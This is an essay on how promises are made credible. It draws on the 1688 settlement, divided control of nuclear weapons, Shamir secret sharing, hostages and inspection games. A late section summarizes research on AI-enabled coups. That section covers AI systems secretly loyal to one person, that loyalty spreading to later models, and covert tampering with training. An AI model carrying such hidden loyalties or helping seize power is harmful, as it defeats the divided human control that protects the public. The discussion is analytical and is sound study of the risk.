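The king can make resistance less likely by robbing only one group. The other group keeps 8 if it stands aside and has only 7 if it helps, even if the resistance succeeds. So it has reason to help only if it thinks standing aside would give it more than a one-in-three chance of being robbed next. In Weingast's analysis, asymmetries like this make it hard for citizens to coordinate without some central guidance.

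Events before the Revolution followed a similar course. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many towns to keep the Whigs, who opposed it, out of Parliament. North and Weingast report that only one of the 104 members elected by these towns was a Whig. The Crown's supporters, mainly from the rival Tory party, did not stop this. But between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on them too, and they joined the Whigs in removing him.

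It is less clear that the settlement established when people should resist in future. North and Weingast believe it set out the conditions that would justify removing a king. Pincus and Robinson reply that it never defined how serious a breach had to be, or how Parliament could assemble if the king refused to call it. William vetoed bills and suspended Parliament's sittings when he disliked a bill it was about to pass, and nobody revolted. If citizens coordinated after 1688, they probably relied on more than the text, including Parliament's annual meetings, where they could compare complaints and agree on a response.

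### Why a ruler may want courtiers who can depose him

William accepted restrictions that James had refused. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a general reason why a ruler might accept restrictions willingly. A leader needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, to defeat his rivals. They will fight only if they expect a reward, but once he has won he may prefer to keep the money.

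In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler has a revenue of 90 a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. Each challenger has 30 captains. To match them, the ruler must promise 30 captains of his own 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total, which leaves him 15. If he has even odds in each battle and discounts future income at 5% a year, keeping this promise is worth 100 to him.

What he could gain by cheating depends on what his captains can do about it:

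- If the captains have no contact with one another, he can cheat some of them without the rest finding out. Captains who foresee this will not join him, and against rivals of this strength he can recruit nobody.
- If the captains meet at court, they can all refuse to fight for him once he has cheated one of them. But he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He therefore cheats, and again nobody joins him.
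- If the court can depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing to him. He keeps his promise, and the captains join.

A ruler is better off with a court that can remove him, just as a company gains from the right to be sued. His captains don't have to judge whether he is honest, but each must still expect the others to act, so the coordination problem remains.

The arrangement protects only the people who can punish the ruler. In Myerson's model, the captains make the ruler keep his promises to them, but nothing prevents the ruler and captains from living off the rest of the population together. The English Parliament of the 1690s was broader than a royal court, but it still represented mainly people with property, which leaves open the question of who restrained them.

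### How much did the king's character still matter?

William and James held similar views of royal power, so their reigns can be roughly compared. Pincus and Robinson point out that William was no republican. He had come to power in the Netherlands in 1672 after riots against its republican leaders, and as a Stuart himself he had good reason to want a strong monarchy. He asked for the customs duties for life, as James had received them, but Parliament refused. When a judge ruled in 1689 that the king could not create overseas trading monopolies without Parliament, William did nothing about it. That he gave way so often despite his views is good evidence that his circumstances restrained him more than his character did.

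William's aims still mattered in one respect. His highest priority was to limit the power of Louis XIV of France, which required far more money than his permanent revenue supplied. Parliament's threat to withhold taxes may have worked so well because only Parliament could pay for this. The threat would have meant much less to a king who was content to stay at peace. In the compliance condition, L was large for William in particular, and lenders could not be sure it would be as large for his successors.

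But Louis XIV fought the same wars without giving up much power, so war alone did not produce these limits. Pincus and Robinson attribute the difference to party politics. The Whigs, who drew support from merchants and manufacturers, wanted an expensive war in Europe and a state able to pay for it. The Tories preferred a cheaper war at sea, and in 1696 their allies in Parliament tried to replace the Bank of England with a rival bank. Whig control of policy therefore gave lenders a reason for confidence that had little to do with the constitution's wording.

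Veto points protect lenders only if someone who holds a veto wants to protect them. David Stasavage has examined how much Britain's financial revolution depended on the long period of Whig rule that began after 1714. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to them and an international financial crisis followed, although the constitutional rules had not changed. Pincus and Robinson add that foreign governments and domestic investors learned to expect sharp changes of policy after each election.

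## What does dividing control among several people achieve?

The veto points of the English settlement split a government's decisions among bodies with different interests. On a smaller scale, people use the same idea to guard acts that one person could otherwise carry out alone, such as signing a large cheque or arming a nuclear weapon. When nobody can act alone, outsiders need only believe that too few untrustworthy people will be in place at the same time to carry out the act, and no longer need to know whether each person is trustworthy.

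### Two people and a code

American nuclear weapons officials speak of an "always/never rule", which means that a weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a two-person rule, which requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, because a guard who can't follow a technician's work offers little protection against that technician.

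The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies the rule to marked areas called no-lone zones. Personnel must report a violation whenever a lone person had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened.

The rule prevents an insider from misusing a weapon alone, and it also affects the compliance condition. The insider must now recruit a colleague. If one colleague in ten would agree, a proposal to a randomly chosen one has a 90% chance of reaching someone who may report it. The chance of punishment, q, is therefore high before the insider touches the weapon.

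A coded lock gives someone far from the weapon a share of control over it. The American version, the permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats the links guard against, but says the original motive was control over allies.

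These locks rule out misuse less completely than sinking a boat rules out retreat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) says they are meant to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Guards can use the delay to recover the weapon, and some weapons also disable themselves when they detect tampering.

### Sharing a secret

A code creates a new problem, because whoever knows it has control. Keeping the code in one place is secure, but it could be lost for good if the person holding it dies or the computer storing it fails. Each extra copy makes loss less likely but theft more likely.

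*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method for dividing a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, each of the 462 possible groups of five must be stopped by a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

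Shamir's method replaces the locks with algebra. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person sharing the secret draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a randomly chosen slope, say 3, which gives y = 7 + 3x. The holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two holders can compare their numbers, see that the line rises by 3 at each step, and count back from 10 to 7.

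The first holder knows only that the line has a height of 10 at x = 1. A line through that point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. To make every answer equally likely, Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, here 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets then fits exactly one line through the holder's point. If three holders must cooperate, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points are needed to determine a parabola. In general, if k holders must cooperate, the scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

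Any group smaller than k is completely unable to recover the secret, whatever its ingenuity or computing power, because its pieces don't contain the necessary information. But the protection ends once k holders combine their pieces. In Shamir's example, a company requires three executives to sign each cheque. They insert cards into a device that reconstructs the company's signing key, uses it and destroys it. Someone who tampered with the device so that it kept a copy of the key could sign cheques alone from then on.

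### How many holders?

Requiring more people to agree makes wrongful action harder, but it also makes legitimate action harder. Shamir warned that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it. Suppose each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that corrupt holders always manage to work together. Suppose also that each holder is unavailable or obstructive with probability 0.1. The two risks are then:

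| Holders who must agree | Chance that wrongful action is possible | Chance that legitimate action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If two of three holders must approve, wrongful action is possible when exactly two are corrupt, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, or when all three are, which has probability 0.001. The total is 2.8%. If all three must approve, wrongful action is possible only when all three are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1%. But a single absence then blocks legitimate action, and the chance of at least one absence is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

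Requiring two of three holders is better than relying on a single holder on both counts, and three of five is better still. Shamir recommended this pattern for keeping keys, with k of n holders needed and n = 2k − 1. Where one error is much worse than the other, a different threshold may be better. A company might accept some delay in paying its bills if that prevents fraud, whereas a hospital might want any one of several doctors to be able to open the drug cabinet in an emergency.

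Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that launching American land-based missiles takes "launch votes" from two crews. The two members of each crew must turn a key and three switches simultaneously to send one vote. Several crews can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

Suppose five crews share control of a missile, and launching it takes any two of them. With the probabilities used above, both members of a crew are corrupt 1% of the time, and at least two crews are wholly corrupt about 0.1% of the time. A crew is out of action if either member is, which happens 19% of the time. But a legitimate launch fails only if at least four crews are out of action, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

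### When one cause corrupts everyone

All of these figures assume that each holder is corrupted independently of the others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a blackmailer, a shared superior or a flaw in common equipment, corrupts every holder at once. The chance of wrongful action under three of three is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1%, about fifty times the earlier figure. With ten of ten it is still 5.0%, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 5%.

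Making a common cause less likely does more good than adding holders. If its probability falls from 5% to 1%, requiring two of three holders to agree gives a risk of 3.8%. That is safer than requiring a committee of a hundred to be unanimous when the probability is still 5%, and far less likely to end in deadlock.

Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who had served on missile crews, described a case in which one organization weakened several safeguards at once. According to Blair (2015), the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, and the crews knew it. Crew members also slept on duty, in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force tolerated it. The safeguards were supposed to require two alert people and a secret code, but there might have been only one person awake, who knew the code.

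The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replied with a 1973 technical manual that gave eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches. He also quoted a declassified official history, which records that the Air Force removed the unlocking code from the launch centres so that it could safely let one crew member sleep. The history supports his main point, that crews had previously held everything they needed to unlock their missiles. But as Bellovin argued in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), an earlier note by Blair had confused permissive action links with other kinds of control, so the episode is poor evidence about the links themselves.

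After 1977, the crews had to receive the code from higher command along with the launch order. This was safer than a rule requiring both crew members to stay awake, because a crew's sleepiness could not affect whoever held the code elsewhere.

### Choosing the holders

On this calculation, dividing control works better when the same bribe, threat, order or technical fault is unlikely to affect all the holders. Several nuclear rules divide control this way. For example, an American unit keeps custody of American nuclear weapons meant for allied forces until it receives a valid order to release them. The unit and the allied forces answer to different governments, so neither government can use the weapons simply by giving orders to its own troops.

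The Air Force also restricts who may form a two-person team. Two people with only interim certification may not work together, since the same gap in vetting could have let both of them through. The guards who control entry to a no-lone zone may not team up with those inside. People who store tamper-evident seals may not install them, which makes it harder to break a seal and secretly replace it. A category of information called Sigma 14 covers ways of defeating a weapon's controls. The Department of Defense also bars people with access to this information from two-person teams that could get access to a weapon, because they know how to misuse one.

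Equipment needs the same variety. Modern American warheads typically contain two switches that block the firing circuit until each receives its own signal. One signal must come from a human operator, while the other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon following its expected flight path. Because the switches respond to different signals, a flaw that triggers one should not trigger the other.

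Holders with different interests may also obstruct one another more often. If each holder blocks legitimate action with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, a rule that requires all three to approve blocks it 48.8% of the time, but a rule that requires only two blocks it 10.4%. A varied group therefore works best with a threshold below unanimity.

Even these arrangements rely partly on judging character. Before anyone can join a two-person team, officials check their background, health and personnel file and interview them. Better screening reduces risk by a larger proportion when control is divided. If it cuts each holder's probability of being corrupt from 10% to 5%, the risk that at least two of three holders are corrupt falls from 2.8% to 0.7%.

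### The person who gives the order

All of these rules bind the people who handle the weapons, but the President has sole authority to order their use. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on preventing anyone from using the weapons before the President authorizes it. The system is designed to carry out the President's order even if the order itself is wrongful.

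The American missile launch system is also designed to make refusal ineffective. Wiese reports that the military's screening programme removes people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who might turn them without orders. If one crew refuses anyway, others can override it. There is good reason for this, since an enemy might attack if it expected American officers to disobey. But it removes a check on most rulers, who need other people to carry out their orders.

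### Rulers who need other people

Myerson's ruler had to keep his promises because his captains could desert him. Rulers also depend on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order they think is wrong. Their ability to refuse is an informal kind of divided control. Obstruction, which appeared in the table as a drawback, protects the public in this case.

Suppose a president needs twenty officers to carry out an illegal seizure of power, and a single refusal would stop it. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines did the work of seventeen of them, the chance that the other three all obeyed would be about 73%.

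Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could weaken the check that divided control provides. Even dictators now rely on other people to fight, govern and produce, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do this work might be loyal to a single person. Militaries would probably be cautious about adopting such systems, but competition with rivals could rush them into it.

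In a real coup, unlike in the calculation, officers watch one another, so their refusals are not independent. A plotter also needs fewer people than the size of the army suggests. Davidson and his colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler might therefore need to automate only a small part of the army.

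They also describe a correlated failure in which someone builds AI systems secretly loyal to one person, and those systems pass the loyalty on to the next generation they help design. An entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so dividing control among a thousand AI officers might be no safer than giving it to one.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar suggested making sure that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. This would help keep control divided, but less so if every branch used the same company's model. She also warned that power could become concentrated more gradually. An automation programme that nobody intended as a coup could still reduce the number of people whose refusal matters.

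One of several objections from readers of the forum LessWrong was that a human takeover might prevent a worse one by AI systems. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, a coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover would be worthwhile once the chance of one exceeded 10%. The reply was that the plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power with few people supervising them, so disloyal systems could easily keep it. If the systems handed power back, they were probably obedient all along, and the coup had prevented little. This answers the claim that coups are a reliable protection, but leaves open whether particular safeguards against coups might make an AI takeover more likely.

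Another reader feared hackers seizing power as much as leaders doing so. Even if the few people in charge of an AI system are trustworthy, an outsider might impersonate one of them or secretly alter the system's training. Dividing control among more people would help only if the intruder could not reach all of them through the same computers.

A monopoly on powerful AI also might not last long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, predicts that rival laboratories will quickly reach similar capabilities, which would make a monopoly less likely. But it also argues that as these capabilities spread, a smaller group could cause serious political disruption by attacking digital infrastructure.

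The most awkward objection is about who would choose the people who share control. A government that feared an AI-enabled coup might appoint its own allies to supervise AI companies, which would add supervisors who all had the same interests. Davidson and his colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. They expect some, such as government oversight of AI companies, to be harder to remove because no one could abolish them alone.

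## How do hostages and bonds make a promise credible?

Dividing control restrains an actor by giving other people a say in what it does. An actor that keeps sole control can still restrain itself by posting a hostage, which it will lose if it breaks its promise. A bond is a hostage in the form of money.

Raub repeats an extreme example from Schelling, in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain from a promise of silence, but no court would enforce it. The prisoner can make his promise credible by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then expose the prisoner if he talks, so he no longer needs evidence of the prisoner's good character.

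### Binding, compensation and signalling

Raub (2004) combined three effects of a hostage in one model. A hostage can make betrayal less tempting, compensate the victim, and reveal something about the party that gives it.

In the trust game, if B gives A a hostage worth 4 to B and forfeits it after half of all betrayals, B loses an average of 2 per betrayal. That cancels B's gain of 2 from betraying, just as a penalty of 4 did. But B hands over the hostage in advance, so A doesn't have to find B afterwards and collect a penalty.

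Compensation reduces A's loss from a betrayal, as insurance does. If A receives something worth 2 after a betrayal, it loses 3 instead of 5. The minimum probability that B is trustworthy for A to rely on it then falls from 5/8 to 3/(3 + 3), or 1/2. If A receives a cash bond of 4 after half of all betrayals, the bond both cancels B's gain and lowers A's average loss by 2.

Some hostages bind the person who gives them but don't compensate the other party if the promise is broken. Raub considers an employer who pays to train an employee and fears the employee will leave. A contract requiring the employee to repay part of the cost if he leaves early binds him and compensates the employer. If he instead buys a house near work, he would have the expense of moving again if he left, but the employer would get nothing.

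The employer may still learn something from the house, because settling nearby weakens an employee's bargaining position only if he has an offer from elsewhere. In Raub's model, a hostage reveals the giver's type only if arranging it costs the reliable type less than the unreliable type. The giver bears this cost even if it keeps its word.

Suppose that posting the hostage worth 4 costs a reliable B 1 and an unreliable B 4. With the hostage in place, neither type can gain more than 3 from A's reliance. Only the reliable B posts it, so A learns which type it faces. If posting costs both types 1, both post. A can still rely on B, because the hostage binds either type, but A does not learn which type it faces.

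Even a successful signal may not reveal B's aims. In Raub's model, the reliable type is one that has no opportunity to betray. The employer who sees the house purchase learns that the employee probably has nowhere else to go, not that he is loyal.

### When an honest party can lose its hostage

A bargain can go wrong even if B keeps its word. The employee may fall ill, for example, and the employer loses the value of the training. Raub's fuller model assumes that B forfeits the hostage in such cases, just as if it had betrayed A.

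Let f be the chance that an honest B fails, and K the hostage's value to B. An honest B loses an average of fK, while a dishonest one loses K. The hostage therefore binds B only if (1 − f)K is at least 2. But B will post it only if fK is no more than 3, which is what B gains from A's reliance. If B's other payoffs stay the same, the limits are:

| Chance that an honest B fails | Smallest hostage that binds B | Largest hostage B will post |
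|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | no limit |
| 10% | about 2.2 | 30 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 60% | 5 | 5 |

Above 60%, no hostage works. Any hostage large enough to deter betrayal would cost an honest B more than the relationship is worth.

A also needs protection in case B tries honestly and fails. Suppose an honest B has a 50% chance of failing, and failure hurts A as much as betrayal would. A's average payoff is then −1 even if B is honest, so A won't rely on B, however firmly the hostage binds B. If the hostage is a cash bond of 4 that passes to A after each failure, A's average payoff rises to 1, and A can rely on B.

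Raub reaches the same conclusions in general form. When failure is likely, a hostage has to compensate A as well as bind B. B objects to posting a very valuable hostage only if B might lose it without doing anything wrong. This may explain why employment contracts usually hold employees liable for only part of the training cost.

### Hostages in trade

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) applied the idea to business contracts in which a firm makes specialised investments it cannot undo. The firm then depends on its trading partner, because the investments are worth much less to anyone else.

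For example, a supplier could spend 60 on a machine that is useful to only one buyer, then 40 on making the goods, and charge 100. If the buyer can cancel freely, he will do so whenever the goods turn out to be worth less than 100 to him, and the supplier will lose the 60. A supplier who foresees this may use ordinary machinery instead, even if that makes the goods more expensive.

Now suppose the buyer leaves a bond of 60, which the supplier keeps if he cancels. Cancelling costs him 60, so he will take the goods whenever they are worth more than 40 to him. This is also best for the two firms together, because the goods cost only 40 more to make once the machine exists. If the buyer cancels, the bond pays for the machine. The supplier can therefore afford to build it without knowing how dependable the buyer is.

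Williamson contrasts commitments of this kind with threats. Both usually involve irreversible investments, but commitments support exchange and generally make it more efficient, while threats arise in rivalry and commonly harm society.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, extends the hostage model to two-way trade, including petroleum exchanges between companies. If two companies each depend on the other for fuel, neither can stop deliveries without endangering its own supply.

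### Why the holder should not want the hostage

In the basic trust game, only B can cheat, but once B gives A a cash bond, A can cheat too, by keeping the money and claiming that B broke its word. If A seizes half of all bonds from honest partners, an honest B expects to lose 2 from a bond of 4. By betraying A, B would gain 2 but lose the whole bond, which is also a net loss of 2, so B does equally well either way. If A seizes bonds more often than that, B does better by betraying A.

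In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes a buyer who orders a hundred bushels of rice at ten dollars each, for delivery in a month. The seller fears that the buyer will refuse the rice, and asks for a deposit. But a deposit tempts the seller to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has the same temptation. Friedman's solution is to pledge something valuable to the giver and useless to the holder, such as the buyer's eldest son, who stays with the seller until the buyer has paid.

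Parisi (2017) uses this difference to distinguish a hostage from collateral, which is generally worth about the same to both parties. He cites Williamson's example of a king under siege who has to hand over one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier. If he loves them equally, giving up either one binds him equally, but the enemy is less likely to keep the uglier one. Parisi applies the same reasoning to golden parachutes, payments an employer promises an employee in case of dismissal. If the payment is too generous, the employee may find a way to get dismissed.

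But a hostage that is useless to A does not compensate A. In the trust game, A's threshold would stay at 5/8 unless the hostage was large enough to bind B. Cash would compensate A but also tempt A to keep it. The parties can give the cash to a neutral custodian, if they can find one they both trust. They can also each post a hostage, which Raub suggests when both sides could cheat.

Parisi also points out that hostages often have no market price, so the holder may be unable to tell how much they matter to the giver. A then has to guess L in the compliance condition, and B has an incentive to exaggerate it.

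### What happens in experiments

Researchers have tested hostages in games where both players can cheat, including the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Before they play, each player can post a hostage, which it loses if it cheats.

If each player posts a hostage worth 1.5, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and only 3.5 by cheating. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, because neither player gains by departing from it. But a player who fears that the partner will cheat still has a reason to cheat, since cheating would then bring 0.5 and cooperating would bring nothing. A hostage worth 2.5 makes cooperating the better choice even in that case. Cooperation is then also the maximin choice, the one whose worst possible result is least bad.

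In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) derived predictions from a game-theoretic model of hostage posting and tested them in several experiments. People's behaviour was broadly consistent with the equilibrium predictions, but maximin strategies, which choose the option with the best worst-case outcome, also helped to explain it. Hostages may therefore need to be large enough to reassure a cautious player as well as to deter a selfish one. A companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), sets out the conditions under which hostages should promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and describes several experiments testing this theory.

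According to Raub, much of the evidence from these and later experiments indicates that compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation. This is a little surprising, because if a hostage already makes betrayal unprofitable, a player who is sure that the partner will respond to incentives needs no compensation. Evidently the players weren't sure that their partners would respond to incentives.

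They may also have responded to the gesture itself. Raub notes that A might see the posting of a hostage as an act of kindness and rely on B in return, while B might keep its word to be consistent with having posted it. Even a hostage of little value could have these effects, so cooperation after a hostage is posted does not by itself prove that the penalty caused the cooperation.

### Did medieval hostages hold agreements together?

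Players in a laboratory can count on the experimenter to collect a forfeited hostage, but medieval rulers had to decide for themselves whether to harm a person they held, often a child.

Bachrach, reviewing recent research, notes that hostages appear in all kinds of written sources throughout the Middle Ages. *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016) describes people holding them as security for property, debts and peace. The main study, *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (Kosto, 2012), emphasizes that one side gave hostages to the other, whereas modern hostage-takers seize them. The threat to the hostage's life was supposed to guarantee the agreement, but people often broke their agreements, and holders rarely executed the hostages.

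Strange History's *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012) reports that Kosto counted about thirty cases of killing out of 1,500, or 2%. This figure is second-hand, and the true proportion may differ. Bennett and Weikert warn that a hostage may appear only once in the surviving records, so historians often cannot learn what happened to him.

The 2% also includes agreements that people kept, but the compliance condition depends on the chance of execution after a breach. If a third of the 1,500 agreements had failed, for example, that chance would have been 6%. A father who stood to gain 2 by breaking his word would then have been deterred only if he valued his child's life at more than 33 on the same scale. Most parents would presumably value it far more highly, but the gain might also be large, such as a castle or a kingdom.

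Friedman tells of one father who took the risk. During England's twelfth-century civil war, King Stephen attacked Newbury Castle, which John Marshal held for Stephen's rival Matilda. Marshal promised to surrender if no help came within three days, and gave his second son, William, as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had William's brother and could make more sons, but Stephen let William live.

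The story comes from a biography written shortly after William's death and may be embellished, but it illustrates a weakness of hostages who are useless to their holders. Stephen had no reason to run off with William, but he also had nothing to gain by killing him once Marshal had broken the agreement. As Friedman notes, Marshal might have kept his word if Stephen had been the sort of man to carry out a pointless threat. Such a hostage binds the giver only if the holder seems cruel enough, or concerned enough about his reputation, to carry out the threat.

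Hostages did not always secure compliance, even when their captors carried out the threat to kill them. When the town of Senlis refused to surrender in 1418, the besieging Armagnac army executed its hostages as it had promised, according to Executed Today's *1418*. Help reached the town, the army withdrew, and its unpaid soldiers, who had hoped to plunder Senlis, began to desert. The people who decided to hold out evidently feared surrender more than losing the hostages.

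Holders could also impose penalties short of death. Bennett and Weikert mention that hostages were fined and imprisoned under King John of England, and that the Danish king Cnut disfigured some of his. They also report one historian's view that early medieval hostages had more to fear from losing honour and status than from physical attack. So a low rate of execution doesn't mean that families could break their promises without consequences.

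Hostages also served other purposes. Under a treaty of 1209, the king of Scots handed over his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John, who displayed them at court as evidence of his power over Scotland. In ancient Rome, foreign princes held as hostages grew up among senators' sons. According to Strange History, they were meant to go home understanding both peoples. In the trust game, this upbringing might raise d, the hostage's reluctance to betray Rome once he became a ruler.

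Medieval hostages were far from a reliable guarantee. It is hard to say how much they helped, because rulers had most reason to demand them from people they expected to cheat. Agreements backed by hostages might have failed often and still lasted longer than they would have otherwise.

### Trade and nuclear weapons

Raub and Keren mention rival gangs that meet in places so public that neither could escape after massacring the other. Both gangs put themselves at risk without handing anything over. States can be in a similar position when they depend on each other's trade, or when each can destroy the other's cities.

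A country that has built factories to supply one foreign market will lose much of their value if a war closes that market. Williamson's analysis suggests that only the specialised part of this trade acts as a hostage. If the country earns 100 from its exports to a rival and could earn 90 by selling the same goods elsewhere, it has only 10 at stake.

Trade resembles a posted hostage only loosely. The trading partners may never have agreed what conduct would end the trade, so neither knows exactly what it must do to keep it. Ending trade also hurts the country that imposes the penalty, which makes that country less likely to act. A government planning a breach can reduce its losses beforehand by stockpiling goods or finding other buyers. And if one side depends much more on the trade, the other may threaten to stop it to extract political concessions. The holder of a hostage faces the same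 temptation to use it to make new demands instead of securing the original promise.

Mutual nuclear vulnerability involves a far larger loss. If a state's loss from the destruction of its cities would be a million times its gain from an attack, even a one-in-a-million chance of retaliation satisfies the compliance condition. But this applies only to attacks that might plausibly bring nuclear retaliation. A state that answers a minor border incursion with nuclear weapons invites the destruction of its own cities, so its rival may not expect it to do so. By contrast, the holder of a medieval hostage could normally carry out an execution without sacrificing his own family.

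In nuclear deterrence, each side's cities are the hostages, and a side can also try to free its own by force. If it could destroy all the other side's missiles in a surprise attack, its cities would be safe and it would no longer be bound. Each side therefore has to protect its missiles from such an attack.

*The Giving of Hostages* (2016) criticizes loose modern uses of the word "hostage" and describes earlier hostages as "emissaries of trust", given to build confidence. It considers how giving hostages might have offered the superpowers a different approach to nuclear deterrence. The people in the superpowers' cities were hostages in a much weaker sense, because neither government had sent them to the other as a pledge, and neither could bring them to safety by keeping a promise for an agreed time.

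The risk of accidents limits how valuable a hostage can be, and that limit matters most here. Suppose that B would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, on the trust game's scale, and that the chance of an accidental war is 0.1% a year. B's expected loss is then 10 a year, more than three times the 3 it gains from an honest relationship with A. Given the choice, B would refuse to post such a hostage. But a state within range of a rival's missiles cannot refuse, and its good conduct does not prevent the rival's accidents.

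## How far can inspection take the place of trust?

A hostage deters cheating only if its holder finds out about it. A state that promises not to build a weapon may be able to build one in secret and so escape even a severe penalty. Inspection raises the chance of punishment, q in the compliance condition, by revealing hidden conduct.

Suppose B gains 2 by cheating and loses 8 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors catch half of the violations on the occasions they check. If they check a share s of all occasions, B's expected loss from cheating is s × 0.5 × 8, or 4s. This loss cancels B's gain of 2 only if s is at least 0.5, so A must inspect at least half of all occasions to make cheating unprofitable.

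### Why some cheating persists

This calculation assumes that A will carry out the inspections. Suppose each inspection costs A 1, and catching a violation spares A a loss of 10. If A inspects half the time, B complies and the inspectors find nothing, so A could save money by not inspecting. But if A stops, B starts to cheat, and inspection becomes worthwhile again.

If both sides make fixed choices, one of them will want to change. In the only equilibrium, both are unpredictable. A inspects half the time, which leaves B indifferent between cheating and complying. B cheats one time in five, which leaves A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because an inspection prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, equal to its cost.

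In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) analysed a game of this kind between drivers and police. He argued that in equilibrium a heavier fine for speeding would reduce policing but not speeding. He called the view that it would reduce speeding the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats the police as part of nature. Unlike the weather, police respond to what drivers do.

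The inspection game gives the same result:

| Change | Occasions A inspects | Occasions on which B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled to 16 | 25% | 20% |
| Cost of an inspection halved to 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Inspections catch every violation | 25% | 10% |

When the penalty doubles, B at first cheats less. A notices and cuts back its inspections, and B's cheating returns to its old level. A ends up no better off, because it saves 0.25 per occasion on inspections but loses 0.25 more through violations it no longer catches. To reduce cheating, A needs cheaper or more accurate inspections. Tsebelis found that rewards for obeying the law have the same weakness as penalties, because the police respond to rewards too.

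Other scholars disputed how widely this holds. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that it holds only in some cases. In *Crime and Punishment*, a published debate between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco objected that the game should be repeated instead of played once. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They found that even when both sides move at the same time, it holds only for discrete choices and small enough changes in the payoffs. In the example, a reward of 2 for compliance would remove B's temptation to cheat, and if the penalty fell below 4, B would cheat even if A inspected every time.

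Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models, one in which each side has incomplete information about the other and one with more choices. Both gave his original result.

For arms agreements, the objection about who moves first matters most. If A could bind itself to inspect on half of all occasions, B would always comply. A would then spend 0.5 per occasion on inspections, instead of losing 2 in the equilibrium without a commitment. Doubling the penalty would then help, because A could halve its inspections without any increase in cheating. But A would have to keep paying for inspections that find nothing. It might bind itself to do this by giving the work to a separate inspectorate with a fixed budget and a required number of visits.

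### Enough transparency, but not too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016 and could save a great deal by limiting their weapons. But Vaynman (2026) notes in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control remains rare, even though it could benefit both sides. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the information inspectors pick up is a bigger drawback of inspections than the expense. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The expense is unlikely to be the main reason arms control is rare, because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming.

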